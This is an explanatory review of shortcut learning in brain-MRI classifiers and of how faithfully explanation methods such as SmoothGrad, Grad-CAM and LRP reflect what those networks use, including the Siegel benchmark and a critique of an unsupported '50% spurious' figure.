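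These results come from an extreme imbalance. On the handwritten digits, the corrections helped substantially only when the link held for more than 85% of the images. The methods also rely on the 5% of images that break the link. If one hospital scanned only patients and another only controls, there would be no such images to repeat, and the penalty would tend to remove the disease signal along with the hospital signal, as ComBat does.

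A brain-scan collection usually contains several cues. *MIMM-X* (2025) extends disentanglement to up to three, again on chest X-rays. With two planted cues, sex and age, it removed information about them from the disease features about as well as rebalancing did, while the other methods tested left a substantial amount. Rebalancing needed a much larger training set because it has to even out every combination of cues.

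### Cues that nobody has recorded

Auditing, editing and disentanglement all need someone to name the cue, so they do not fully solve the problem of unknown shortcuts that sceptics raise about attribution maps. *MIMM-X* leaves the discovery of unknown cues to future work. Leave-one-site-out tests can show that a network fails at a new hospital, but not which cue is responsible.

Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, propose a warning sign that doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. A network that has learned a shortcut can ignore most of the image, so its internal features should retain less information about the input. The team trained networks to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, with a small white patch in the corner of every even digit. The features retained more information about the image at first, then sharply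 less as the network began to rely on the patch. At about the same point, its error on digits without the patch started to rise. With photographs of faces, the networks also retained less information when hair colour predicted gender than when it did not.

The signal was much weaker when the patch appeared on only some of the even digits, which is closer to what happens in hospital data. The calculation also applies only to an idealised network with infinitely wide layers. A low value does not prove that the network has learned the wrong thing, because a dementia classifier that used only the hippocampus would also discard most of the scan.

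## Which explanation methods are faithful on brain MRI

All three views of attribution maps depend on how accurately a map shows what the network uses. On brain scans, popular methods can give opposite results for the same network. Siegel and colleagues showed this with a network that predicts age from a T2 FLAIR scan, a type of MRI on which fluid looks dark and many lesions look bright.

### Opposite maps of one network

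Such networks tend to overestimate the age of people with neurodegenerative disease. Researchers therefore use maps to see which damage the networks mistake for ageing. Siegel and colleagues compared 142 people with multiple sclerosis to controls of similar age, sex, education, income and genetic background. They made a map for each person, kept the positive scores, and tested at every voxel whether these scores differed between patients and controls.

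Multiple sclerosis often enlarges the ventricles. In maps from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, the ventricles contributed more to the predicted age in patients than in controls, as if the network treated their enlargement as a sign of ageing. Three other methods gave the ventricles less importance in patients, as if the network had learned to discount the effects of the disease. These were SmoothGrad, Input × Gradient (which multiplies each voxel's gradient by its value) and DeepLift (which compares the network's activity on a scan with its activity on a reference image). The methods disagreed in the same way when the team retrained the network from another random starting point.

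The team's claim that the two accounts cannot both be true is slightly too strong for SmoothGrad and LRP, because SmoothGrad's gradients measure sensitivity while LRP measures contribution. Very large ventricles could contribute a lot to the predicted age even if a further small change in them made little difference. But DeepLift also estimates contributions, and its maps agreed with SmoothGrad's. Some of the maps are therefore probably wrong, and we can't tell which by looking at them.

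### Building a task with a known answer

Siegel and colleagues built a benchmark to find out which methods err, using scans of about 45,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They changed what the network had to predict but left the images unaltered. If the answer depends on one known region, a map that highlights a distant region is suspect.

They chose ten measurements: the brightness of the pallidum and the putamen, the volumes of the hippocampus, caudate, lateral ventricle and brain stem, the thickness of two folds of the cortex, and the surface area of two others. The raw measurements would not do, because a network can estimate the hippocampus from the ventricles. The team corrected each one as follows:

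1. Collect other measurements of the same people, 99 for a target deep in the brain or 444 for one in the cortex. Leave out everything related to the target. For the left hippocampus, this excludes the volume and brightness of both hippocampi.
2. Run a principal component analysis on this collection. It finds weighted combinations of the measurements, g₁, g₂ and so on, that capture as much as possible of the variation between people. Early components reflect things like head size and general tissue loss.
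3. Use linear regression to predict the target measurement v from the first k components.
4. Keep the residual, the part that the regression fails to predict:

c = v − (b₀ + b₁g₁ + … + bₖgₖ)

Suppose a woman's left hippocampus measures 3.4 cm³, and the regression predicts 3.7 cm³ from the rest of her brain. Her corrected value is −0.3 cm³. A man with a larger head might have a left hippocampus of 4.1 cm³ and a predicted volume of 4.4 cm³, which gives the same corrected value. The network has to predict this corrected value from the scan.

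The correction made the signal much more local. For the hippocampus, the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay in or near the target rose from 11% to 90%. It rose to only 45% for the brain stem and 52% for the thickness of the short insular gyrus, a small fold deep in the side of the brain.

### The masking check

The team then set the target region to zero in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. Because these networks had seen the holes in training, the usual objection to erasing parts of a scan doesn't apply. R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for, fell from 0.72 to 0.04 for the hippocampus, from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate, and to 0.00 for seven of the other eight targets. For the eighth, the brain stem, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31, so other parts of the image still contained a good deal of information about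 it.

The more tissue Siegel and colleagues removed around the region, the less precisely this check locates the signal. They give the margin as 20 mm in one passage and 2 mm in another. A 20 mm margin around the hippocampus would take out much of the temporal lobe and part of the neighbouring ventricle, so the check would show only that the information lies within 2 cm of the target.

An R² of zero also does not prove that the intact network ignores the rest of the brain. To predict c, a network has to estimate the hippocampus and subtract the value expected from the rest of the brain. The other regions are therefore suppressor variables. They cannot predict c alone, because the regression has removed their linear relationship with it, but they improve the prediction when combined with the hippocampus. A faithful map might therefore give them some importance. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge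 this and argue that in medicine a map should favour the regions directly related to the target. Their benchmark thus scores maps on how well they locate the target, which is close to faithfulness but not the same.

### From single regions to brain age

The ten corrected measurements form the simplest of four stages. For the next stage, the team invented two diseases that each involve two regions. A person has the first disease if the corrected area of the gyrus rectus, a fold on the underside of the frontal lobe, is above the 60th percentile and the corrected volume of the caudate is at or below the 40th. The second disease combines a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. After the team excluded people with intermediate values, about a quarter of the remaining participants were patients. The networks diagnosed 83% of people correctly for the first disease and 80% for the second,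 while always answering "healthy" would have been correct for about 75%.

Another network predicted the amount of white matter damage visible on FLAIR scans, with an R² of 0.93. These lesions are real, and their locations vary from person to person. Software had already outlined them in each scan, so the team could compare each person's explanation map with that person's lesions.

In the last stage, predicting age, the correct explanation isn't known. The team ranked 101 brain regions by their importance in each person's map and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. Choosing 17 regions at random would give about three matches. This tests whether a map is plausible, so a method could do well without describing the network correctly.

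### Scoring the maps

Before scoring, the team discarded the sign of each voxel's importance, blurred the map slightly and kept only the top 1% of values. The main score is relevance mass accuracy:

relevance mass accuracy = importance inside the correct region / total importance in the map

A map with 30% of its importance inside the hippocampus scores 0.30 on the hippocampus task. For the single-region tasks, the team also measured two rates. The true positive rate is the share of cases in which the correct region ranks among the three most important in the brain. The false positive rate is the share of cases in which a map gives high importance to tissue more than 2 cm from the target, where "high" means above the 99th percentile of the values within 2 cm of the target.

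The table gives these rates for eight of the ten measurements, leaving out the brain stem and the ventricle. The LRP column shows the lowest and highest rates among four common sets of propagation rules.

| Measurement | True positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, Grad-CAM (last layer) | False positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 99% | 71% | 1% | 11–45% |
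| Putamen, brightness | 99% | 0% | 1% | 26–48% |
| Caudate, volume | 100% | 84% | 0% | 29–59% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 99% | 6% | 0% | 41–72% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 99% | 0% | 4% | 86–99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 100% | 14% | 22% | 63–86% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 99% | 68% | 5% | 23–35% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 99% | 61% | 2% | 8–22% |

SmoothGrad also had significantly higher relevance mass accuracy than every version of LRP and Grad-CAM when the team combined the tasks. The main chart rescales these scores within each task, giving the best method 1 and the worst 0, so it shows the ranking of the methods but not how far apart they are. The ranking was much the same when the team repeated the work with a DenseNet-121 network instead of ResNet-50.

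### Why Grad-CAM missed the target

Grad-CAM builds its map from the last convolutional layer. A standard ResNet-50 halves the image resolution five times by that layer, so for a 1 mm scan each cell spans about 3 cm of brain, which is larger than most of the targets.

Coarseness is only part of the explanation, since earlier layers have finer grids and did worse on average. Moving back one block of layers raised the true positive rate for the hippocampus from 6% to 65% but lowered it for the caudate from 84% to 8%. In the earliest block, the rate never exceeded 5%.

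Siegel and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM relies on a network's last layer responding to whole objects, as it does for photographs. A network that recognises dogs, for example, combines edges into ears and ears into heads. A white matter lesion is just a patch of unusually bright voxels, so a network may represent it in an early layer, but Grad-CAM maps from early layers are noisy and fragmented.

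### Why LRP marked unrelated tissue

LRP maps have fine detail, but they often highlighted tissue far from the target, frequently on both sides of the brain. LRP had more false positives for the hippocampus than for the gyrus rectus, even though the hippocampus network was much more accurate, so poor network accuracy does not explain the errors.

Siegel and colleagues propose three causes, which they have not yet tested separately. Popular LRP rules may favour sharp changes in brightness, such as those at the borders of the ventricles and the brain stem. The rules may also exaggerate the importance of voxels with extreme values, which occur in the same places. Finally, they discard negative contributions or give them less weight.

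The way an LRP rule treats negative contributions can produce a false positive. Suppose a network's output is 2. The target region contributes 2, and the edge of a ventricle contributes 5 through one filter and −5 through another, so the edge has no net effect. The basic LRP rule passes back all the contributions and correctly gives the target 2 and the edge 5 − 5 = 0. A rule that passes back only positive contributions divides the output between the target and the edge in the ratio 2 to 5, so the target gets 0.57 and the edge gets 1.43, or 71% of the total. Another common rule, which counts positive contributions twice and subtracts the negative ones once, gives the edge 0.86, or 43%.

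Two results from the benchmark fit this account. First, Input × Gradient, which corresponds to applying the basic rule throughout the network, performed well. Second, there were fewer false positives when the first layer divided relevance evenly among the voxels under a filter, whatever their brightness. The four rule sets form two pairs that differ only in whether the first layer does this. Across the eight tasks, even division lowered the average false positive rate from 54% to 36% in one pair and from 56% to 42% in the other. A bias towards extreme brightness would explain the improvement, but the remaining errors must have other causes.

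### Why SmoothGrad did well

SmoothGrad averages gradients, so it needs neither a rule for dividing relevance nor a layer that represents whole objects. The team used the default settings of a standard software package, with 20 noisy copies per scan. SmoothGrad was less precise on individual patients' lesions, and it can also mark the wrong tissue, with a false positive rate of 22% for the postcentral gyrus.

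SmoothGrad's advantage over LRP and Grad-CAM is clearer than its advantage over other gradient-based methods. DeepLift and Input × Gradient were also reliable, and Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad partly for theoretical reasons. Input × Gradient treats a voxel value of zero as neutral, although zero has no such meaning in a brain scan. DeepLift needs a reference image, and using the average brain is an arbitrary choice.

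Researchers have mostly used the methods that did badly. In two surveys of medical imaging, published in 2022 and 2023, Siegel and colleagues counted 32 uses of Grad-CAM and closely related methods on brain images, 8 of LRP and 1 of SmoothGrad. Rahman and colleagues observe that neuroimaging studies often choose a method without considering its weaknesses.

### The ranking reverses on photographs

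To test whether the type of image was responsible, the team applied the same methods to 7,769 labelled photographs from ImageNet. The correct region was now the outline of the labelled object. LRP and Grad-CAM scored well, and SmoothGrad scored lower. Siegel and colleagues conclude that developers adapted LRP and Grad-CAM to photographs, where objects have clear outlines, and that these adaptations do not suit brain scans.

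The photographs provide weaker evidence than the brain scans. Nobody corrected their labels so that only the object could predict them, and a network may recognise a boat partly by the water. A map that traced the boat would score well whatever the network used, while one that faithfully showed the water would score badly. The reversal therefore shows that LRP and Grad-CAM outline objects well, but not necessarily that they are more faithful on photographs. The team also discarded negative importance and kept the top 5% of pixels when scoring photographs, whereas for brain scans they ignored the sign and kept the top 1%.

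### An earlier test with artificial lesions

Before this benchmark, researchers usually altered the images so that they knew which pixels an explanation should highlight. *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) added three to five bright artificial lesions to each of thousands of MRI slices from healthy young adults. A network had to tell whether the lesions were round or irregular. If the lesions covered 200 pixels, the score was the share of the 200 pixels ranked most important by the explanation that lay inside them.

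The team compared seven methods, including LRP, DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. Scores varied widely between methods and between images, and even a network that classified almost every slice correctly could produce a very poor map for a particular slice. Networks pretrained to recognise sex from MRI slices produced better maps than equally accurate networks pretrained on ImageNet. The ranking of methods may therefore depend on the network as well as on the kind of image.

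Oliveira and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, so their results don't confirm or contradict the later ranking. The lesions in their study were also bright spots with clear borders, which should suit a method that favours contrast. Siegel and colleagues object to using inserted shapes at all, because a network that learns to find them may behave differently from one that measures natural anatomy.

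No independent group appears to have repeated the Siegel benchmark. The University of Tübingen project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* will extend the approach to more types of network and disease patterns between 2026 and 2028. Several of the benchmark's researchers work at the institute where the project is based.

### The dispute over LRP

Siegel and colleagues consider the usual LRP rule sets provisional on brain scans until someone develops rules adapted to MRI. They do not reject LRP itself, and they cite Input × Gradient as evidence that its basic principle works. They discussed the implementation with Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, two of LRP's inventors, though this doesn't mean that either accepts the conclusions. The criticism also applies to the team's own field, since Kerstin Ritter, one of the benchmark's two senior researchers, took part in the Alzheimer's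 study by Böhle and colleagues and in a similar LRP study, *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, by Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019).

LRP's developers do not seem to have published a reply. The closest thing to a defence is *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues, 2025), which came out about five months before the benchmark. The team, which included another of LRP's inventors, Klaus-Robert Müller, applied LRP to networks that predict age. They added up the relevance in each brain region and compared it with measurements of that region in 1,855 people. Relevance correlated with cortical thickness, grey matter volume and the condition of the white matter, all of which change with age. They conclude that such networks, combined with LRP, can reveal biologically relevant patterns.

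The strongest correlation Hofmann and colleagues found, 0.69, was between the volume of the ventricles and the relevance LRP assigned to them. A network that estimates age from the ventricles would produce this result. But an LRP rule that favours sharp borders could also contribute, since larger ventricles have more border and the relevance was summed over the whole region. LRP and SmoothGrad also gave contradictory results for the ventricles in multiple sclerosis. The correlation with a known sign of ageing makes the maps plausible, but deciding between the two explanations requires a task in which the ventricles carry no information, like the corrected measurements.

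### A benchmark without confounds

Siegel and colleagues deliberately kept confounds out of the single-region tasks. The correction removes whatever the target shares with head size, age and other general influences, and the T1-weighted scans all came from one scanner model. A misplaced highlight is therefore easier to attribute to the explanation method. However, the benchmark tests only whether a map can locate a compact piece of anatomy, not whether it can reveal that a network relies on the scanner or the patient's sex.

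A method that scores well on this benchmark may still fail to expose a shortcut, because the benchmark keeps only the top 1% of each map. The network described earlier relied on both the scanner and a shrunken hippocampus. A faithful map of 1.2 million voxels gives the hippocampus 44% of the total importance and the scanner a larger share, but spreads the scanner's share so thinly that almost none of it reaches the top 1%. Among the 12,000 voxels that remain, the hippocampus accounts for more than 99% of the importance. If the hippocampus were the target, this map would get a nearly perfect score, even though the scanner determines every diagnosis.

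SmoothGrad's strong results here are therefore compatible with its failure to show a blurred background in the X-ray experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. A hospital could use it to investigate which structure a network measures, but a map with no sign of a shortcut would not rule out a diffuse one.

### Shortcut findings that relied on LRP

LRP findings are most doubtful when the supposed shortcut is a sharp edge. Tinauer and colleagues used a rule that passes back only positive contributions, and the benchmark's nearest equivalent had the highest average false positive rate of the four rule sets, at 56%. Their maps put most of the relevance along the boundary of the brain, where a bias towards contrast would also put it. This weakens the evidence that a network trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans uses the outline. It does not affect the evidence from their networks' accuracy on black-and-white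 images, which does not depend on LRP.

The 56% may not apply directly to their network, which was much smaller than a ResNet-50 and designed partly to make LRP maps easier to interpret. They could measure the error by training the same small network on a corrected measurement, such as caudate volume, and checking whether the LRP map still follows the edge of the brain. Making SmoothGrad maps of the existing networks would be even quicker.

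The evidence for the horse classifier's shortcut is stronger, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing the pictures, a test that doesn't depend on the LRP maps being right. The highlighted source tag was poor evidence by itself, since Clark and colleagues got false alarms in their watermark experiment using the same LRP settings as the original study of that classifier.

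Similar doubts apply to shortcut studies based on Grad-CAM, including most of the work by Achara and colleagues on sex in Alzheimer's classifiers. They compared maps from several networks, so errors common to all the maps may partly cancel out. The specific regions that their method links to sex are less certain, because Grad-CAM often ranks the wrong regions highest on brain MRI.

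## What share of explanations reflects spurious associations

An accurate explanation can still mislead if the network has learned a spurious association. Siegel and colleagues write that, in practice, "up to 50%" of explanations may reflect such associations. They attribute the figure to "empirical studies" but cite only one, which compared heatmaps from an Alzheimer's classifier with a map of the disease drawn from earlier research. That study did not count spurious explanations, and nobody else appears to have measured their share.

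### What the cited study measured

The cited 2023 journal article first appeared as a preprint, *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022). In it, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues asked whether heatmaps highlight the parts of the brain that Alzheimer's disease is known to affect. They trained five types of convolutional network on ADNI scans of 250 people with the disease and 252 healthy people. The best network correctly classified 87.25% of people whose scans were not used in training.

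The team explained this network's decisions with LRP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail to a Grad-CAM map by combining it with Guided Backpropagation. They averaged each method's heatmaps. As a reference, they used a map summarising 77 studies of brain structure in Alzheimer's disease, which together reported 773 affected locations.

To compare the maps, the team ignored the sign of each score and looked only at grey matter. They smoothed and thresholded each average heatmap in 850 ways and reported the version that matched the reference best. The best Dice overlaps were 0.502 for LRP, 0.540 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.550 for Integrated Gradients.

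The team took these overlaps as support for the heatmaps. In the group's later summary, *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025) repeat the results, writing that the heatmaps "overlap well" with the reference and that a linear classifier's activation pattern reached only 0.363. The team doesn't test for a spurious cue or classify any explanation as spurious in either the preprint or the summary.

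Siegel and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 50%. Two of them, Kerstin Ritter and Mohamad Habes, also worked on the study they cite. Elsewhere in the article, the team cites that study more accurately, as an example of checking explanations against known biology. They posted the article in August 2025 and do not appear to have revised it since.

### Why a Dice overlap of 0.5 is not a 50% error rate

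Dice overlap is twice the shared area of two regions divided by the sum of their areas:

Dice = 2 × shared voxels / (heatmap voxels + reference voxels)

Very different heatmaps can get the same score:

| Heatmap | Reference | Shared | Dice | Share of heatmap outside the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 voxels | 1,000 voxels | 500 voxels | 0.50 | 50% |
| 333 voxels | 1,000 voxels | 333 voxels | 0.50 | 0% |
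| 3,000 voxels | 1,000 voxels | 1,000 voxels | 0.50 | 67% |

In the second row, every highlighted voxel lies in tissue that the disease affects. The score is low only because the heatmap leaves out two thirds of that tissue. For any Dice score D, the share of the heatmap outside the reference can range from zero to 1 − D/(2 − D). For the best score in the study, 0.550, the upper limit is 62%.

A Dice score also describes an area, whereas Siegel and colleagues make a claim about how many explanations reflect spurious associations. Suppose 50 of 100 patients' heatmaps highlight only the hippocampus and the other 50 highlight only a scanner artefact in the frontal lobe. The average heatmap gives the two places equal importance, as it would if all 100 heatmaps highlighted both equally. The average therefore can't show whether the artefact affects half of the explanations or all of them.

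A mismatch with the reference can have many causes besides a spurious association. The network may need only part of the affected tissue for its diagnosis, or it may use a region to correct for noise. The mapping method may be wrong, as LRP and Grad-CAM often were in the Siegel benchmark. Patients lose tissue in different places, and an average heatmap emphasises the places they have in common. The reference also gives only 773 points, so somebody had to decide how far the affected region extends around each one, and its 77 studies may have missed regions where the damage is slight.

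A low score may mean little. For example, in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging-Based Dementia Diagnosis*, Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on the same sagittal slices, which are side views of the head. The networks were similarly accurate, but the most important 10% of pixels in their average maps hardly overlapped, whichever explanation method the team used. They suggest that several combinations of features can lead to the same diagnosis, because dementia affects many regions that vary together.

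A network that relies on a spurious association can also get a high Dice score. Ageing and dementia both shrink the hippocampus, so a network that mainly detected old age could produce a heatmap that matches the reference. Wang and colleagues compared only grey matter, so relying on the skull or the edge of the image would not have lowered a network's score.

The sample contained at least one possible shortcut. All 34 people from ADNI3, a later phase of the ADNI project, were patients. If ADNI3 scans look different from earlier ones, a network could identify these people, 14% of all the patients, from that difference alone. If the difference were a slight change in contrast across the whole brain, the heatmap would hardly show it.

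The scores are not strong evidence for the heatmaps either. If the reference covered a third of the grey matter, a heatmap highlighting all the grey matter would score 0.5. The linear classifier's score of 0.363 suggests that 0.5 was not guaranteed, but choosing the best of 850 versions would have raised the scores.

### Counting importance outside the brain

Importance outside the brain is easier to count, because no brain disease should be visible there. Martin and colleagues trained dementia classifiers on single slices through the middle of the head, using scans from 25 American centres, and left the skull in the images. They applied eleven explanation methods, kept the most important 10% of each map, and measured the proportion of these pixels lying outside a standard outline of the brain.

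Most of the highlighted pixels were inside the outline, except in the average Grad-CAM map and some maps from LIME and occlusion. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. Martin and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the methods rather than the networks. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, and LIME and occlusion are prone to noise.

This pixel count can detect only cues outside the brain. The patients in the training set were on average 5.2 years older than the controls, and 51% of the patients were women, compared with 66% of the controls. The maps highlighted the ventricles and white matter, which change with age as well as with dementia. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that these highlights may partly reflect age or sex. A network that used age as a shortcut would still pass their check, because the signs of ageing are inside the brain.

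Testing on other hospitals' scans would not necessarily expose the age shortcut. A three-dimensional network from the same study had a balanced accuracy of 83.4% on new people from the original collection and 85.4% on people from ADNI. This is good evidence that the network did not rely on a quirk of the original scanners. But the ADNI patients were also older than their controls, by 4.8 years, so an age shortcut would have worked almost as well there.

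Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026), in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, trained seven types of network on scans of 101 schizophrenia patients and 91 controls. All seven averaged above 70% accuracy, with no significant differences between them. The team made Grad-CAM maps for the scans each network classified correctly and measured how much of the importance lay inside the brain, allowing a margin around it because Grad-CAM blurs its maps. They rejected any network with more than half of the importance outside this area. Four of the seven failed, although the team applied the limit less strictly to the maps of healthy people.

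Jelitzki and colleagues write that some of the networks based their decisions mainly on areas outside the brain, which contained only a uniform background because the team had stripped the skull from every scan. The team suggests that these networks may have memorised the dataset. The networks may instead have used the outline of the brain, a cue that skull-stripping can introduce, as Tinauer and colleagues found with Alzheimer's disease. Alternatively, the maps may be wrong, since filters in the last layer can respond to an empty background and Grad-CAM often missed the correct region in the Siegel benchmark. Jelitzki and colleagues did not alter the outline or any other suspected cue to see whether the diagnoses changed.

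Four of the seven networks failed, but this doesn't mean that 57% of explanations are spurious. The team examined one trained network of each type, all on the same small dataset, and chose the 50% limit themselves. Even if the seven networks were a random sample and every failure were a real shortcut, the 95% confidence interval for the share of networks that rely on shortcuts would run from 18% to 90%.

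Passing the test was not strong evidence of a sound network either. In two of the remaining networks, the team looked for the voxels whose importance differed most between patients and controls. The top 1% in one network shared no voxels with the top 1% in the other. Both networks highlighted frontal regions, which earlier research had linked to schizophrenia, and the team took this as support for the maps.

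### Why the literature does not supply a figure

A review could in principle add up the shortcuts that other researchers have found. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (2024), reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analyzed 37 of them in detail. They sorted the 37 into papers on detecting shortcuts and papers on reducing their effects. They found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging do not report shortcuts or test for them.

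That finding concerns what researchers check and doesn't measure how many models would fail. Dividing 37 by 173 gives 21%, but this is only the proportion of papers the team selected. Counting the shortcuts described in the 37 papers would not help much, since researchers usually test a new detection method on models known or suspected to have a shortcut.

Published explanations would also be a poor basis for a count. According to Rahman and colleagues, neuroimaging researchers often support their explanations with intuition, hypotheses and earlier findings, an approach open to bias. If they accept a map because it highlights the hippocampus and investigate further only when it highlights the skull, they will tend to miss shortcuts that resemble disease.

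### How much of a network's features a cue explains

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that gives a percentage for each suspected cue, but this is a share of a network's internal features, not of its explanations. The paper starts from a weakness in the usual check, which uses a simple classifier to predict a cue from those features. If most of the patients in the test data are men, the classifier can partly infer sex from the features that represent the disease. The network may then appear to rely on sex when it does not.

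ICON analyzes all the recorded cues and the diagnosis together. It first finds independent patterns in a layer's features that vary with them. It then divides each pattern's variance among the cues and the diagnosis, and assigns any variance that several of them could explain to the strongest contributor. The unexplained variance remains a separate share, which indicates that the list of cues may be incomplete.

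The team tested ICON on simulated images, where they could change one cue at a time and measure how much the network's features changed. They scored each method by its distance from the correct shares, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the layer before the output, ICON scored 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods, but it still misassigned about a fifth of the importance.

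In another test, the team added an artificial microscope border to some photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer. As they raised the proportion of melanoma training images with the border from 0% to 90%, the border's share of the importance in the network's output rose from about 0% to 43%. They also audited a network trained without the border, using images in which the border was closely linked to melanoma. ICON attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the border, while the usual check attributed up to 12% to it.

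Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to two networks for brain MRI, using 30 recorded cues. One network was designed to recognise binge drinkers among middle-aged and older people, and was right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. ICON identified sex as a shortcut. The other network predicted age, and ICON found no substantial shortcut. Finding a shortcut in one of two networks reveals almost nothing about how common shortcuts are, because the sample is so small and the team chose both networks for the interesting research questions they raised.

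### A study that could estimate the share

A study estimating this share would first need to define a population of models, such as every published network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a T1-weighted scan, or every such product that hospitals can buy. The researchers would then test all of them or a random sample. Testing only the networks that developers have made public could bias the result, because those developers may also be more careful.

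Each test scan would need labels for the likely confounds, including site, scanner model, age, sex, head motion and the software used to prepare the image. The researchers would then change one cue at a time and record the effect on the network's score S:

Δ = S(original scan) − S(same person, cue changed)

Scanning the same people on different machines, or with and without head movement, would test the scanner and motion cues. Δ would count as evidence only if it were clearly larger than the difference between two scans taken under identical conditions. Researchers cannot change a person's age or sex, so those cues would require less direct tests, such as comparing networks trained on balanced and unbalanced data.

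The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a spurious explanation, because a single percentage would be meaningless without that definition. In the two-scanner example with 350 and 150 patients, the scanner affects every person's score but never changes a diagnosis. The share of spurious explanations is therefore 100% if any effect on the score counts, and 0% if only a changed diagnosis counts. For a patient on scanner A with a shrunken hippocampus, the scanner supplies 44% of the evidence for disease (0.85 of 1.95 in log odds).

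These interventions would show how often predictions depend on a spurious cue. To find out how often explanations reveal this, the researchers would also need a mapping method with known error rates on the same types of network. Suppose 20% of the predictions depend on a spurious cue. If the maps show the cue in half of those cases and falsely show it in 40% of the others, the share of maps that appear spurious is

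0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.42

Simply counting suspicious maps would give an estimate of 42%, more than twice the true figure. The University of Tübingen project may help measure such error rates, but its targets have known anatomical locations, so cues that cover the whole brain would need a separate test.

The number of models would matter more than the number of scans. A network that has learned to rely on scanner differences is likely to do so for many people, so a thousand maps from one network provide much less information than one map from each of a thousand networks. If 30 out of 100 randomly chosen networks relied on a spurious cue, the 95% confidence interval for the whole population of networks would be 21% to 40%. The estimate would be a minimum, because researchers could test only for recorded cues.
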